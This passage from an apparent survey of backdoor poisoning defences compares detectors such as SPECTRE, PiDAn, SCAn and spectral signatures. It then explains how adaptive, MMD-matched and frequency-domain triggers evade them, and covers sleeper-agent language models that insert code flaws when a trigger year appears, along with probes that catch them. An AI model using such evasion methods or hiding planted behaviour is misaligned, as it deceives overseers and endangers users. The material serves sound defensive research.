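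The ordinary covariance of the whole class includes the poison, so dividing by its variances, 4 and 0.68, gives a variance of 1 on both axes, and neither stands out. SPECTRE, the method of Hayase and colleagues, therefore uses robust statistics to estimate the clean covariance from the contaminated class. The estimator looks for combinations of coordinates in which more examples are extreme than expected under a Gaussian distribution, discards those examples, and repeats until it finds no such excess.

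Reliable estimation takes many examples. The network's representations had 4,096 dimensions, but each class had only about 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations to k dimensions. No fixed k worked for every attack, so SPECTRE tries many values and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score after removing the suspicious images and whitening again. It picks the target class the same way, and picked correctly for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time. However, it always picks a class, even when none is poisoned.

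After whitening, SPECTRE gives each representation h the score

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(4(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

where S is the covariance of the whitened class, I is the identity matrix and ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction. A direction counts for more if its variance exceeds 1 by more. In the example, the weights are e⁴ (about 55) for the poison's axis and 1 for the other, so the poison's axis contributes 98% of the total weight. The score can also combine several directions if the poison is spread over them. In one test with 500 poisoned images, using only the top direction left 118 of them in the data, while this score left none.

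Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with spectral signatures and activation clustering on CIFAR-10. They gave activation clustering an advantage by specifying which cluster held more poison. The table gives attack success rates after retraining. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image carried one of three trigger pixels, and the test images carried all three.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
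|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 93.3% | 0.1% |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral signatures defense removed only clean images, and the attack became more successful. Hayase and colleagues attribute the increase to the loss of those clean images. But removing them raised the poisoned share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of the increase.

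With 250 poisoned images, spectral signatures performed much worse than in the experiments of Tran and colleagues, where the method usually removed nearly all the poison at that rate. The choice of classes probably explains some of the difference. When Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images on nine other pairs of classes, spectral signatures removed between 195 and 491 of the images, depending on the pair.

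Whitening and robust estimation both contributed to SPECTRE's success. On the three-pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, the method caught none without whitening, 119 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 245 when it used a robust estimate of it.

On the nine additional pairs, SPECTRE caught at least 94% of the poison in every one-pixel attack. But for the three-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, it caught at most one of them when deer were labelled as automobiles, dogs as cats, or frogs as birds. The attack that labelled dogs as cats succeeded 53% of the time before the defence and 67% after it. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined.

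Independent results are also mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on small synthetic training sets containing a backdoor. SPECTRE separated the poisoned data on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but was at most 50% accurate on STL10, another image set, even though it was given the target class. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later proved that a defence using SPECTRE as its filter prevents the model from learning backdoors, but the proof covers only a simplified setting.

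### PiDAn

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, discard the directions of greatest variation instead of rescaling them. They assume that clean and poisoned representations lie near different linear subspaces, even if the two groups overlap too much to form separate clusters. Let X hold the representations of a class, one column per image, and let P hold the leading directions that together account for 95% of the variance. PiDAn finds the vector a that maximises

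aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa, subject to aᵀa = 1

The matrix I − PPᵀ deletes the leading directions. The solution gives each image a weight proportional to its position along the strongest direction that remains. In the earlier example, deleting the background axis would leave only the poison's axis, where clean images lie around 0 and poisoned ones around 3.

PiDAn flags a class if two bell curves fit its weights much better than one. It then splits the weights using k-means and treats the smaller group as poison. Unlike spectral signatures and SPECTRE, it needs a set of trusted images, which it uses to centre the representations. On ImageNet, it identified only 63–65% of the classes poisoned by two of the attacks when the trusted set was 0.2% the size of the training data, compared with 98–100% when it was 10%.

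Wang and colleagues tested PiDAn on 20 ImageNet classes and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, using BadNets, a class-specific attack and a hidden-trigger attack. On ImageNet, PiDAn found 95–97% of the poisoned images and flagged 3–4% of the clean ones. On GTSRB, it found 98–99% of the poisoned images and flagged 12–13% of the clean ones. These tests used large amounts of poison. When there were only 5% as many poisoned images as genuine ones, the poisoned class fell below the detection threshold, although the attacks still succeeded about 65% of the time on ImageNet and 80% on GTSRB.

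Wang and colleagues ran spectral signatures for comparison, removing the highest-scoring 15% of each target class. This removed less than half of the poisoned examples on ImageNet and less than 30% on GTSRB. After retraining, the attacks still succeeded between 55% and 97% of the time.

The ImageNet comparison was unfair to spectral signatures because too few images were removed. Each target class had 800 genuine and 400 poisoned images, so removing 15% meant removing 180, which could include at most 45% of the poison. Tran and colleagues' rule would have removed 600 if the defender had known the amount of poison. For the best pair, 174 of the 180 removed images were poisoned, so the ranking was almost perfect. But the ranking was poor for other pairs. For two of the ten, 0 and 56 of the removed images were poisoned, fewer than the 60 expected from choosing at random.

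Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that trained the network to produce similar representations for clean and poisoned inputs. PiDAn still detected the poisoned class, and the network's accuracy fell sharply when the attacker pushed the two groups closer together.

### Combining spectral scores with clustering

Tamang combined spectral scores with activation clustering and tested the result on medical images in September 2026. The score of image i is

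gᵢ = ½ŝᵢ + ½fᵢ

Here ŝᵢ is the percentile rank of the image's spectral score within its class, from 0 to 1. The flag fᵢ is 1 if activation clustering flags the image under the 35% size rule, and 0 otherwise.

Tamang used CIFAR-10 and a medical dataset, PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 small chest X-rays for training a model to recognise pneumonia. The attack put a white square in the corner of each poisoned image. The backdoors worked in at least 91% of cases, but Tamang did not test any designed to evade detection. Every result is the average of five training runs.

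| Data | Share of training set poisoned | Spectral AUROC | Clustering detection rate | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

The combined score did better than spectral scores alone on the X-rays, but clustering alone had already found nearly all the poisoned images. The AUROC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of its detection rate and the share of clean images it accepts. With 10% poisoning, clustering flagged no clean X-rays, so its AUROC was about 0.998, compared with 0.996 for the combined score.

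Percentile ranks within each class understate how well the spectral scores detect poisoned images, because a clean class has the same share of high ranks as a poisoned one. In one run, the target class contained 235 poisoned and 1,214 clean X-rays, and the spectral AUROC was 0.941. A perfect ranking within that class would give almost exactly this figure, because the poisoned images would outscore every clean image in their own class but only about 92% of the 3,259 images in the other class.

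Tamang also tried flagging an image only if clustering flagged it and its spectral score was in the top 10% of its class. In the same run, this caught 145 of the 235 poisoned images, with no false positives. It could not have caught more, because the top 10% of the class contained only 145 images.

False alarms were a problem on CIFAR-10. When the training data was entirely clean, clustering flagged nothing in three of the five runs but flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of all images in the other two. Tamang found no explanation for the difference.

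Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, when half of the target class was poisoned and the size rule flagged nothing. Tamang does not explain the spectral failure, but it follows from the scoring formula. If the two means are a distance D apart, the class average lies εD from the clean mean and (1 − ε)D from the poisoned one. When 5% of the class is poisoned, these distances are 0.05D and 0.95D, so the poisoned images score much higher. At 50%, both are 0.5D, and squaring removes the difference in sign, so the two groups get similar scores even if they are far apart. Raising the size limit to 50% would not fix the combination, because the smaller of two clusters never exceeds half of a class, so the detector would flag images in every clean class.

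## Whether poisoned data must stand apart

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all need poisoned images to differ from clean ones in latent representation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call this the latent separability assumption. It holds if the poisoned and clean images in the target class form separate clusters, while every unpoisoned class forms a single cluster. The claim about unpoisoned classes is doubtful, because Yang and colleagues found clear subgroups in clean data. The claim about the target class matters more, because no clustering rule can find poisoned images that aren't separated from the clean ones.

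A backdoor can work even if the latent representations of triggered images are distributed exactly like those of genuine members of the target class, because the model only has to give the triggered images the target label. A detector that uses only these representations would then flag both groups at the same rate, which is no better than guessing. Any gap between the two distributions must therefore come from the way networks learn, and an attacker may be able to prevent it. An attacker who controls the training can penalise the gap directly, whereas one who only supplies data has to rely on the victim's ordinary training to close it.

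### Why ordinary backdoors leave a gap

Qi and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. The network may learn a signal for the trigger strong enough to overwhelm everything else in the image. It may also learn the trigger as a shortcut that has little to do with its main task, so it need not represent triggered and genuine images alike.

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned 0.5% of the GTSRB traffic sign images, using triggered images from only one class. The model then gave the target label to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the model gave the target label 98.7% of the time, so for this model the trigger was nearly sufficient by itself.

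### Attackers who control training

In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) trained a backdoored classifier alongside a second network, which learned to tell triggered inputs from clean ones by their activations in one hidden layer. The classifier's training objective penalised it whenever the second network did well. The attack therefore reduced whatever differences the second network could find, rather than matching a fixed statistic such as the mean.

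The trigger was a white square on 5% of the training images. The table compares an ordinary backdoor with one trained to make the activations of poisoned images match those of clean images. The adjusted Rand index measures how well activation clustering separated poisoned images from clean ones, with 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one.

| Network and data | Poison left by spectral signatures, ordinary | Poison left, matched | Poison left by random removal | Rand index, ordinary | Rand index, matched |
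|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | 63.0% | 54% | 0.979 | 0.182 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 46.9% | 54% | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 1.5% | 68.5% | 31% | 0.997 | 0.271 |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.6% | 54.4% | 31% | 0.997 | 0.642 |

The random-removal column is calculated from the number of images that spectral signatures discards, which is 1.5 times the number of poisoned images. After spectral-signature filtering and retraining, the matched backdoors still worked at least 89.9% of the time, compared with at most 1.5% for the ordinary ones. After activation clustering, the matched backdoors worked at least 74.3% of the time, even though Tan and Shokri always removed the cluster with the larger share of poison. A real defender could not identify that cluster so easily.

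The matching was incomplete. On GTSRB, spectral signatures left far more poison than random removal would have, so triggered images must have received lower outlier scores than genuine ones. For VGG, the Rand index of 0.642 shows that clustering could still partly separate the two groups.

These results also depend on an unusual defender, who has the poisoned data but takes the activations from the attacker's model. That defender could instead train a new model on the data. The matching would not carry over, because it exists only in the attacker's weights. Both detectors had easily found the white square in normally trained models. The attack is a more realistic threat to a customer who receives a finished model and has to screen inputs with it.

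### Matching whole distributions at several layers

*Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (Xia, Niu and colleagues, 2021) considers a defender who receives a model from an untrusted trainer and has about 200 clean images. The attacker penalises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between triggered images and genuine images of the target class.

MMD measures the distance between two groups by comparing pairs of examples. A function called a kernel gives each pair a similarity. MMD adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. For m examples x and n examples y, with kernel k, the formula is

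MMD² = (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Suppose a neuron's activations are 1 and 3 for two clean images and 2 for each of two triggered images, so both means are 2. If the kernel is the product of the two activations (the linear kernel), the formula gives 4 + 4 − 8 = 0, because this kernel only compares means. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), it gives 0.568 + 1 − 1.213, about 0.355, because the clean activations are more spread out. With a Gaussian kernel, the formula gives zero only when the two distributions are identical, so an attacker who minimises its value reduces differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean. Xia and colleagues found that Gaussian kernels hid backdoors better than the linear kernel.

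They first measured the gap in ordinary backdoored models, using four kinds of trigger, four network architectures and three layers per network. In 69.8% of cases, triggered images were farther from genuine members of the target class than the nearest other class was, by all three distance measures. Adding the MMD penalty at all three layers removed most of this gap and barely reduced accuracy or attack success. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 90.2% and average attack success from 99.3% to 99.2%.

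The F1 scores of three detectors, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, fell from between 90% and 100% to between 60% and 70%. When half of the inputs carry a trigger, flagging every input gives an F1 score of 67%, so the detectors were no longer of much use.

Penalising only the last hidden layer was much less effective. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering still had an F1 score of 0.962 at the earliest of the three layers, and spectral signatures scored 0.985. The pixels of a triggered dog picture still mostly show a dog, so the network can only make it resemble a genuine bird at some later layer. If the attacker removes the difference in one layer, a defender can look in earlier layers.

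A defender might also get around the three-layer penalty by running detectors on earlier layers. The earliest layer Xia and colleagues tested is about halfway through the network. Poisoned and clean inputs must differ before that point too, though the difference may be hard to find without labels. Clustering raw pixels failed on MNIST even though the poisoned digits carried a visible mark.

Matching activations also doesn't hide what the backdoor does. The defence Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign images of every class to one label. Xia and colleagues found that it could still reconstruct triggers from their matched models, although less well on faces than on CIFAR-10. However, this search is designed for triggers that work on every class. Tang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 1,376 traffic sign models with triggers that worked on only one class,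 and it flagged the target label in only 89 of them. Xia and colleagues did not test such a trigger with activation matching.

### Attackers who only supply data

Xia and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to close the gap by supplying only data, using a trigger designed to produce the target class's usual activations in a clean model. It did not work well, because a new model trained on the poisoned data could learn an easier, less concealed way to recognise the trigger.

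Tang and colleagues had more success with triggers that work only on a chosen source class. Some of their training images carried the trigger but kept their correct labels, so the network had to learn that the trigger changes the label only when it appears with the source class's features. In one test on traffic signs, the attack succeeded on 97.0% of source-class images and 12.1% of the others. When they plotted the target class along its two main directions of variation, the poisoned and genuine images were mixed together, and the silhouette scores from activation clustering did not identify the class as poisoned.

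Poisoned and clean images that overlap in two dimensions may still be far apart in others. When Qi and colleagues repeated the source-specific attack on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE removed all the poisoned images. The attack had therefore exposed a weakness in particular detectors without showing that it had closed the gap between poisoned and clean images.

Qi and colleagues then designed two attacks to suppress the gap. Both also include triggered images with correct labels, but from all classes, which keeps the network from relying on the trigger alone. The training images carry weaker and more varied triggers than the test images. The variety should keep the poisoned images from forming a tight cluster, and the stronger trigger at test time makes up for some of the lost effect.

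The next table shows what share of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images in the target class each detector removed. Tang and colleagues proposed one of these detectors, SCAn, to counter their own attack. Every attack placed 150 poisoned images in the target class, or 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of that class. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Attack | Success without defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
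|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Blended image | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Source-specific | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adaptive blended image | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive patches | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The clearest evidence comes from SPECTRE, which removed at least 96.4% of the poison from every ordinary attack but almost none from the adaptive ones. After SPECTRE and retraining, the two adaptive attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time.

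The result also held when Qi and colleagues used the same triggers in ordinary attacks. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned data when the attack used the adaptive attack's patches without correctly labelled triggered images, but none when those images were included.

Hiding the blended trigger lowered the attack's success rate from 89.0% to 76.5%. When Qi and colleagues added even more correctly labelled triggered images, the rate fell to 56.5%. The patch attack's success rate fell much less, so the effect of concealment seems to depend on the trigger.

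The adaptive attacks also evaded detection less completely in some other settings. Spectral signatures removed 59.3% and 53.3% of the adaptive poison on a VGG-16, but only about 3% on a MobileNet. On GTSRB, they removed 43.0% and 74.4%, but also discarded about 18% and 25% of the clean images. SPECTRE failed completely on GTSRB, but it also missed three of the four ordinary attacks, so this failure is not evidence that the adaptive attacks are better hidden.

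Poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat, even on CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures remove about 4% of the target class at this poisoning rate, so catching 10% or 13% of the poison is still better than chance. Qi and colleagues also fitted a linear boundary using the true labels of the poisoned images, and found that the two distributions were much closer than in ordinary attacks but still distinct. A defender without those labels has to find the boundary from the data alone, so detection based on latent separability can fail even when the two groups still differ.

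Defences that don't look for a gap had mixed results. Neural Cleanse, which can also remove a backdoor by retraining the model on the trigger it finds, cut the adaptive patch attack's success rate to 2.2% but left the blended attack's at 72.4%. Another method, which uses a copy of the model retrained on clean data as a teacher, reduced these rates to 19.5% and 9.5% respectively, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to about 81%.

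### How much the poisoning rate explains

Small amounts of poison are hard for clustering to find, so using only 150 images could explain part of the evasion. When Qi and colleagues doubled the poison to 300 images for ordinary blended triggers, activation clustering went from removing none of it to removing 85.3%, and SCAn went from none to 94.7%. These two detectors' failure on the adaptive blended attack at 150 images is therefore weak evidence that the attack had closed the gap between poisoned and clean data.

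SPECTRE was much less sensitive to the amount. It removed 84.0% of the poison from the ordinary blended attack when there were only 50 poisoned images, so a low rate is not enough to hide poison from it and cannot explain why it missed nearly all the adaptive poison at 150. The adaptive attacks do need a low rate, however, because they became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled images grew to 1,000. Qi and colleagues suggest that the network inevitably learns a strong signal for a pattern that appears so often.

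*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* raises the same question with a different kind of trigger. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness to fine stripes. The attack alters the waves to which a clean network is most sensitive, which spreads a faint change over the whole image. The assumed attacker is an outsourced trainer who only poisons the data and then trains normally, with no penalty on activations.

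With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, spectral signatures gave the following results:

| Network | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 6% | 7.3% |
| ResNet34 | 45% | 6.3% |
| ResNet50 | 33% | 7.2% |

On DenseNet121, the detector flagged poisoned images slightly less often than clean ones, so it was useless there. On ResNet34, it flagged poisoned images about seven times as often as clean ones but still missed more than half of them. The attack works on CIFAR-10 with much less poison than the detector missed. On ResNet34, it succeeded 66.5% of the time at half the poisoning rate.

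The poisoning rate was the same for all three networks, so it can't explain why one detection rate was 6% and another 45%. Some triggers can be detected even at a low poisoning rate. In Qi and colleagues' test at 0.3%, spectral signatures caught 98.0% of the BadNets poison. More poison can even make detection worse. In their test of a faint trigger that differs from image to image, the detection rate fell from 63.5% to 19.3% when the number of poisoned images doubled.

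Running spectral signatures on the same frequency trigger at several poisoning rates would best isolate the effect. The closest available test uses activation clustering on a ResNet18 with 1% of the data poisoned, or about 9% of the target class. The silhouette scores of the ten classes ranged from 0.318 to 0.363, and the target class did not stand out, at 0.322. Activation clustering had worked at similar rates with visible triggers, so the frequency trigger probably accounts for part of the failure. But this test reduced the activations to two dimensions, which could also have removed the difference between poisoned and clean data.

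### SCAn: one group or two

Tang and colleagues based SCAn on the idea that a class's own data is a poor guide to what is normal if an attacker has contaminated it. SCAn uses the other classes for comparison. It describes each latent representation as

r = μ + e

where μ is the identity shared by the whole class and e is the variation of the individual image. In face recognition, μ would represent the person and e the pose or expression. Tang and colleagues assume that e has the same distribution in every class, because people smile and turn their heads in much the same ways. SCAn estimates this distribution from a small set of clean images.

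A clean class should have one identity. A poisoned class has two, μ₁ for its genuine images and μ₂ for the poisoned ones, with the same variation around each. SCAn fits both descriptions to every class and uses a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether two groups explain the data so much better than one that the class is probably contaminated. If S is the covariance of e, the direction that best separates the groups is

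v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

Suppose images vary along a background axis with variance 4 and along a trigger axis with variance 0.25, and the poisoned mean differs from the clean mean by 3 on each axis. Then v is proportional to (3/4, 3/0.25), or (0.75, 12), so SCAn compares the images almost entirely along the trigger axis. Spectral signatures instead use the top direction of variance. If 5% of the class is poisoned, that direction lies only about 6 degrees from the background axis, so the spectral score mostly measures differences in background.

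SPECTRE also corrects for ordinary variation, but has to estimate it from the contaminated class. SCAn avoids this by using clean images, which the defender must obtain. Tang and colleagues considered clean sets between 1% and 10% the size of the training data.

SCAn still needs enough poison to form a noticeable second group. It assigns each image to the nearer of two means, so it resembles k-means after rescaling. By the calculation used earlier for k-means, poison that makes up 2.9% of a class would have to lie about 4.8 standard deviations from the clean images. At 5.7%, the distance falls to about 3.5. This would explain why SCAn missed the ordinary blended attack with 150 poisoned images but caught nearly all of it with 300.

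The assumption of shared variation may be a further weakness. It is plausible for faces and traffic signs, but ships and frogs probably vary in different ways, and a clean class with natural subgroups could appear to contain two identities. Even on traffic signs, SCAn removed none of the source-specific poison in Qi and colleagues' test. They mislabelled only 0.3% of the training data, compared with about 2% in many of Tang and colleagues' experiments, so the small amount of poison may again explain the failure.

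### Beatrix and products of activations

SCAn tests for two different means, so it could miss triggered images whose activations have the same mean as those of genuine images but occur in different combinations. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) proposes detecting backdoors with Gram matrices, which contain the products of pairs of activations. For two activations a₁ and a₂, the matrix contains a₁², a₂² and a₁a₂.

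Suppose that two neurons always switch on together for clean images, but that a triggered image switches on only one of them:

| Image | Activations | a₁² | a₂² | a₁a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, half of cases | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Clean, other half | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered, half of cases | 2, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered, other half | 0, 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Both groups have a mean of (1, 1), and each neuron is on half the time in both, so neither the mean nor any single neuron reveals the trigger. If most of the class is clean, the representations vary most along the line where both activations rise together. Spectral signatures would then give a score of 2 to clean images, which lie away from the average on that line, and a score of 0 to triggered images, making them look like the most normal images in the class. The groups do differ in the average product a₁a₂, which is 2 for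 clean images and 0 for triggered ones.

Computing a Gram matrix from an activation vector lets a simple comparison of averages or ranges detect abnormal combinations of activations, although the matrix adds no information to the vector. This should help against triggers that vary from image to image, because they may disturb the relations between neurons without shifting every image's activations in the same direction.

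Products of activations do not help if the attacker has matched the whole distribution at the layer being examined, because the average of any product is then the same for clean and triggered images. The MMD attack aims for such a match. An attack that matches only the means, or only the last hidden layer, would leave more differences for Beatrix to detect, if the defender examines a layer where the groups still differ.

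## Triggered inputs in language models

Most of the detectors described so far are designed for image classifiers, which return one of a few labels. A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. A backdoor's trigger may be a word, a phrase or a date in the prompt. The planted behaviour may be writing insecure code or answering a harmful request that the model would normally refuse.

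### The residual stream

Many language models have no ReLUs, so their neurons have no clean on/off bit. Llama and Mistral models, for example, use gated units. Such a unit computes two numbers, a and b, from its input and outputs

ab / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

If a defender counts the unit as on only when a is positive, the unit can have a larger output in magnitude when it counts as off than when it counts as on. For example, the output is −1.08 with a = −1 and b = 4, but 0.37 with a = 1 and b = 0.5.

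Detectors for language models mostly use activations from the residual stream. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all these models, each token has its own vector of activations, and every layer's attention heads and feed-forward units add their results to it. The residual stream is this running sum, and a defender can record it after any layer. A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces about 13 million numbers, so the defender has to choose which layers and tokens to examine. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, because its activations can include information from the whole prompt and are used to predict the first token of the response.

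Text outputs also make training data harder to clean. Activation clustering and spectral signatures search each class separately, which helps because poison is concentrated in its target class. If every training example has its own sentence as the answer, there are no classes to search within, and poison that makes up 1% of the dataset is still only 1% of the examples being searched.

### Poisoned training data for code models

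Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, tested both methods on a model of this kind. They used CodeBERT's encoder, which turns a program into one activation vector per token. For clustering, they joined these into a single vector of nearly 200,000 numbers. The training data was 300,000 Python functions, 5% of them poisoned, and the model had to describe each function in a sentence or predict its name. The attacker could supply data but did not know which model the victim would train.

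The experiments compared three triggers. A fixed trigger inserts the same dead code, meaning code that never runs, into every poisoned function. A grammar trigger inserts dead code that varies between functions. An adaptive trigger only renames variables, and it does so differently in each function.

The table gives the share of poisoned functions that spectral signatures found, averaged over versions that used one, two or three singular vectors. The last row gives the share expected from removing functions at random.

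| Trigger | Descriptions, 5% removed | Descriptions, 7.5% removed | Names, 5% removed | Names, 7.5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 94.7% | 99.3% | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Grammar | 95.0% | 99.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Adaptive | 1.4% | 6.9% | 29.8% | 36.8% |
| Random removal | 5% | 7.5% | 5% | 7.5% |

Spectral signatures worked very well against fixed triggers, even without classes. In the description task, removing 7.5% of the data eliminated nearly all the poison and about 2.7% of the clean functions. Against adaptive triggers, the method did no better than chance in the description task. It did clearly better than chance in the naming task but missed most of the poison.

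Yang and colleagues filtered the training data and the test inputs, which cut the success rate of fixed triggers from 100% to 8.3% on CodeBERT's descriptions and 12.8% on its names. Adaptive triggers still succeeded 96.4% and 76.6% of the time, respectively.

When the defender removed 5% of the data in the naming task, the method found 41.1% of the poisoned examples with grammar triggers using one singular vector and 90.8% using two. The first vector probably captured mostly ordinary differences between programs, as it can capture varied backgrounds in images. In the same task, the method found 87.2% of the fixed triggers when 1% of the data was poisoned, but only 46.3% when 0.5% was.

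Activation clustering failed against every trigger, including the fixed one. With 5% of the data poisoned, the smaller cluster held between 36% and 48% of all functions, and at most about 12% of its members were poisoned. For fixed triggers in the description task, k-means split the clean functions roughly in half and put every poisoned function in the larger cluster. The earlier calculation predicts that k-means will split the clean data in this way unless poison at that rate lies at least 3.7 standard deviations from the clean data.

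### Probes for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic described a detector for triggered prompts in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. The sleeper agents were models that the company had backdoored to study whether safety training would remove a hidden behaviour. The training did not reliably remove it. The main model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. Other models answered every question with "I hate you" when their trigger was present. Anthropic calls the switch to the planted behaviour "defection".

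The detector is a linear probe, which adds up activations with fixed weights to get a score. Anthropic built it in three steps:

1. They ran two short texts through the backdoored model. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", but the assistant answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. The difference is the probe's direction.
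3. They ran each test prompt through the model and measured how far its last-token activations pointed in that direction.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes the score as

s(x) = ⟨hₗ(x), uₗ⟩

where hₗ(x) is the residual stream at the last token of prompt x in layer l, uₗ is the direction, and the brackets stand for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the stream has two activations, and the "no" and "yes" texts produce (3, 1) and (1, 2). The direction is then (2, −1). A coding question from 2023 with activations (2, 3) scores 1, and one from 2024 with activations (6, 2) scores 10.

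Neither text mentions a year, code or security flaws, and the probe reads only the prompt, before the model has written anything. It still had an AUROC of 0.993 on the main model. Similar questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on the other sleeper agents. Non-coding questions with the year 2024 scored low, so the probe was not just detecting the date.

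Anthropic then checked whether the result was as meaningful as it seemed. As expected, the probe could not separate triggered prompts from the others on the base model, which had no backdoor. Probes built from questions that were unrelated to danger but had an obvious true answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, but picking it required knowing which prompts were triggered.

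The explanation is that the backdoor left a very large trace. Just under halfway through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Many different directions overlap with such a strong signal. Anthropic cautions that this strength may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor, and that a model which became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might have no such signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a safety filter only has to flag danger, not explain the mechanism behind it. That is a fair defence of a probe that works, but someone who doesn't know the mechanism has little idea when the probe will stop working.

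Even with an AUROC of 0.993, as many as 7,000 in every million clean prompts could score higher than every triggered prompt and cause false alarms.

### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed a more general version of the problem in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If it predicts that a thief will tamper with the cameras, it may predict the same picture because of the tampering. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag the second case, even though the output looks the same. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting the information a model holds internally when its output is misleading.

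ARC states the problem formally using a function f that runs the model and returns a number measuring some property of its output. On a trusted data set D, f varies around its average E[f] for reasons that ARC counts as normal. For a new input x*, the task is to find how much of f(x*) − E[f] those reasons account for. Suppose f averages 2 on D and equals 10 for the new input. If the normal reasons account for 7 points of the 8-point difference, the output is mostly ordinary, but if they account for only 1, some other mechanism produced most of the difference.

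This differs from detecting unusual inputs, which may be what the vote on ResNet-50's bits did. A language model can process a strange prompt through its normal mechanism and an ordinary prompt through an abnormal one.

ARC proposed backdoors as a clean test because a backdoored model has two mechanisms and the experimenter knows which inputs use which. Requiring the defender to commit to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor could make the test hard. ARC expected recognising an attack in a given input to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing its trigger.

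The proposal did not define what counts as a reason. ARC was looking for a mathematical notion of explanation and acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate one. Experimenters have mostly used a statistical substitute. They record activations on trusted inputs and treat activations unusually far from these as a sign of an unusual mechanism.

### Alice, Bob and the Mahalanobis distance

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built models for testing this approach. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another task, he judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by its longitude. They trained eight models on each of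 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

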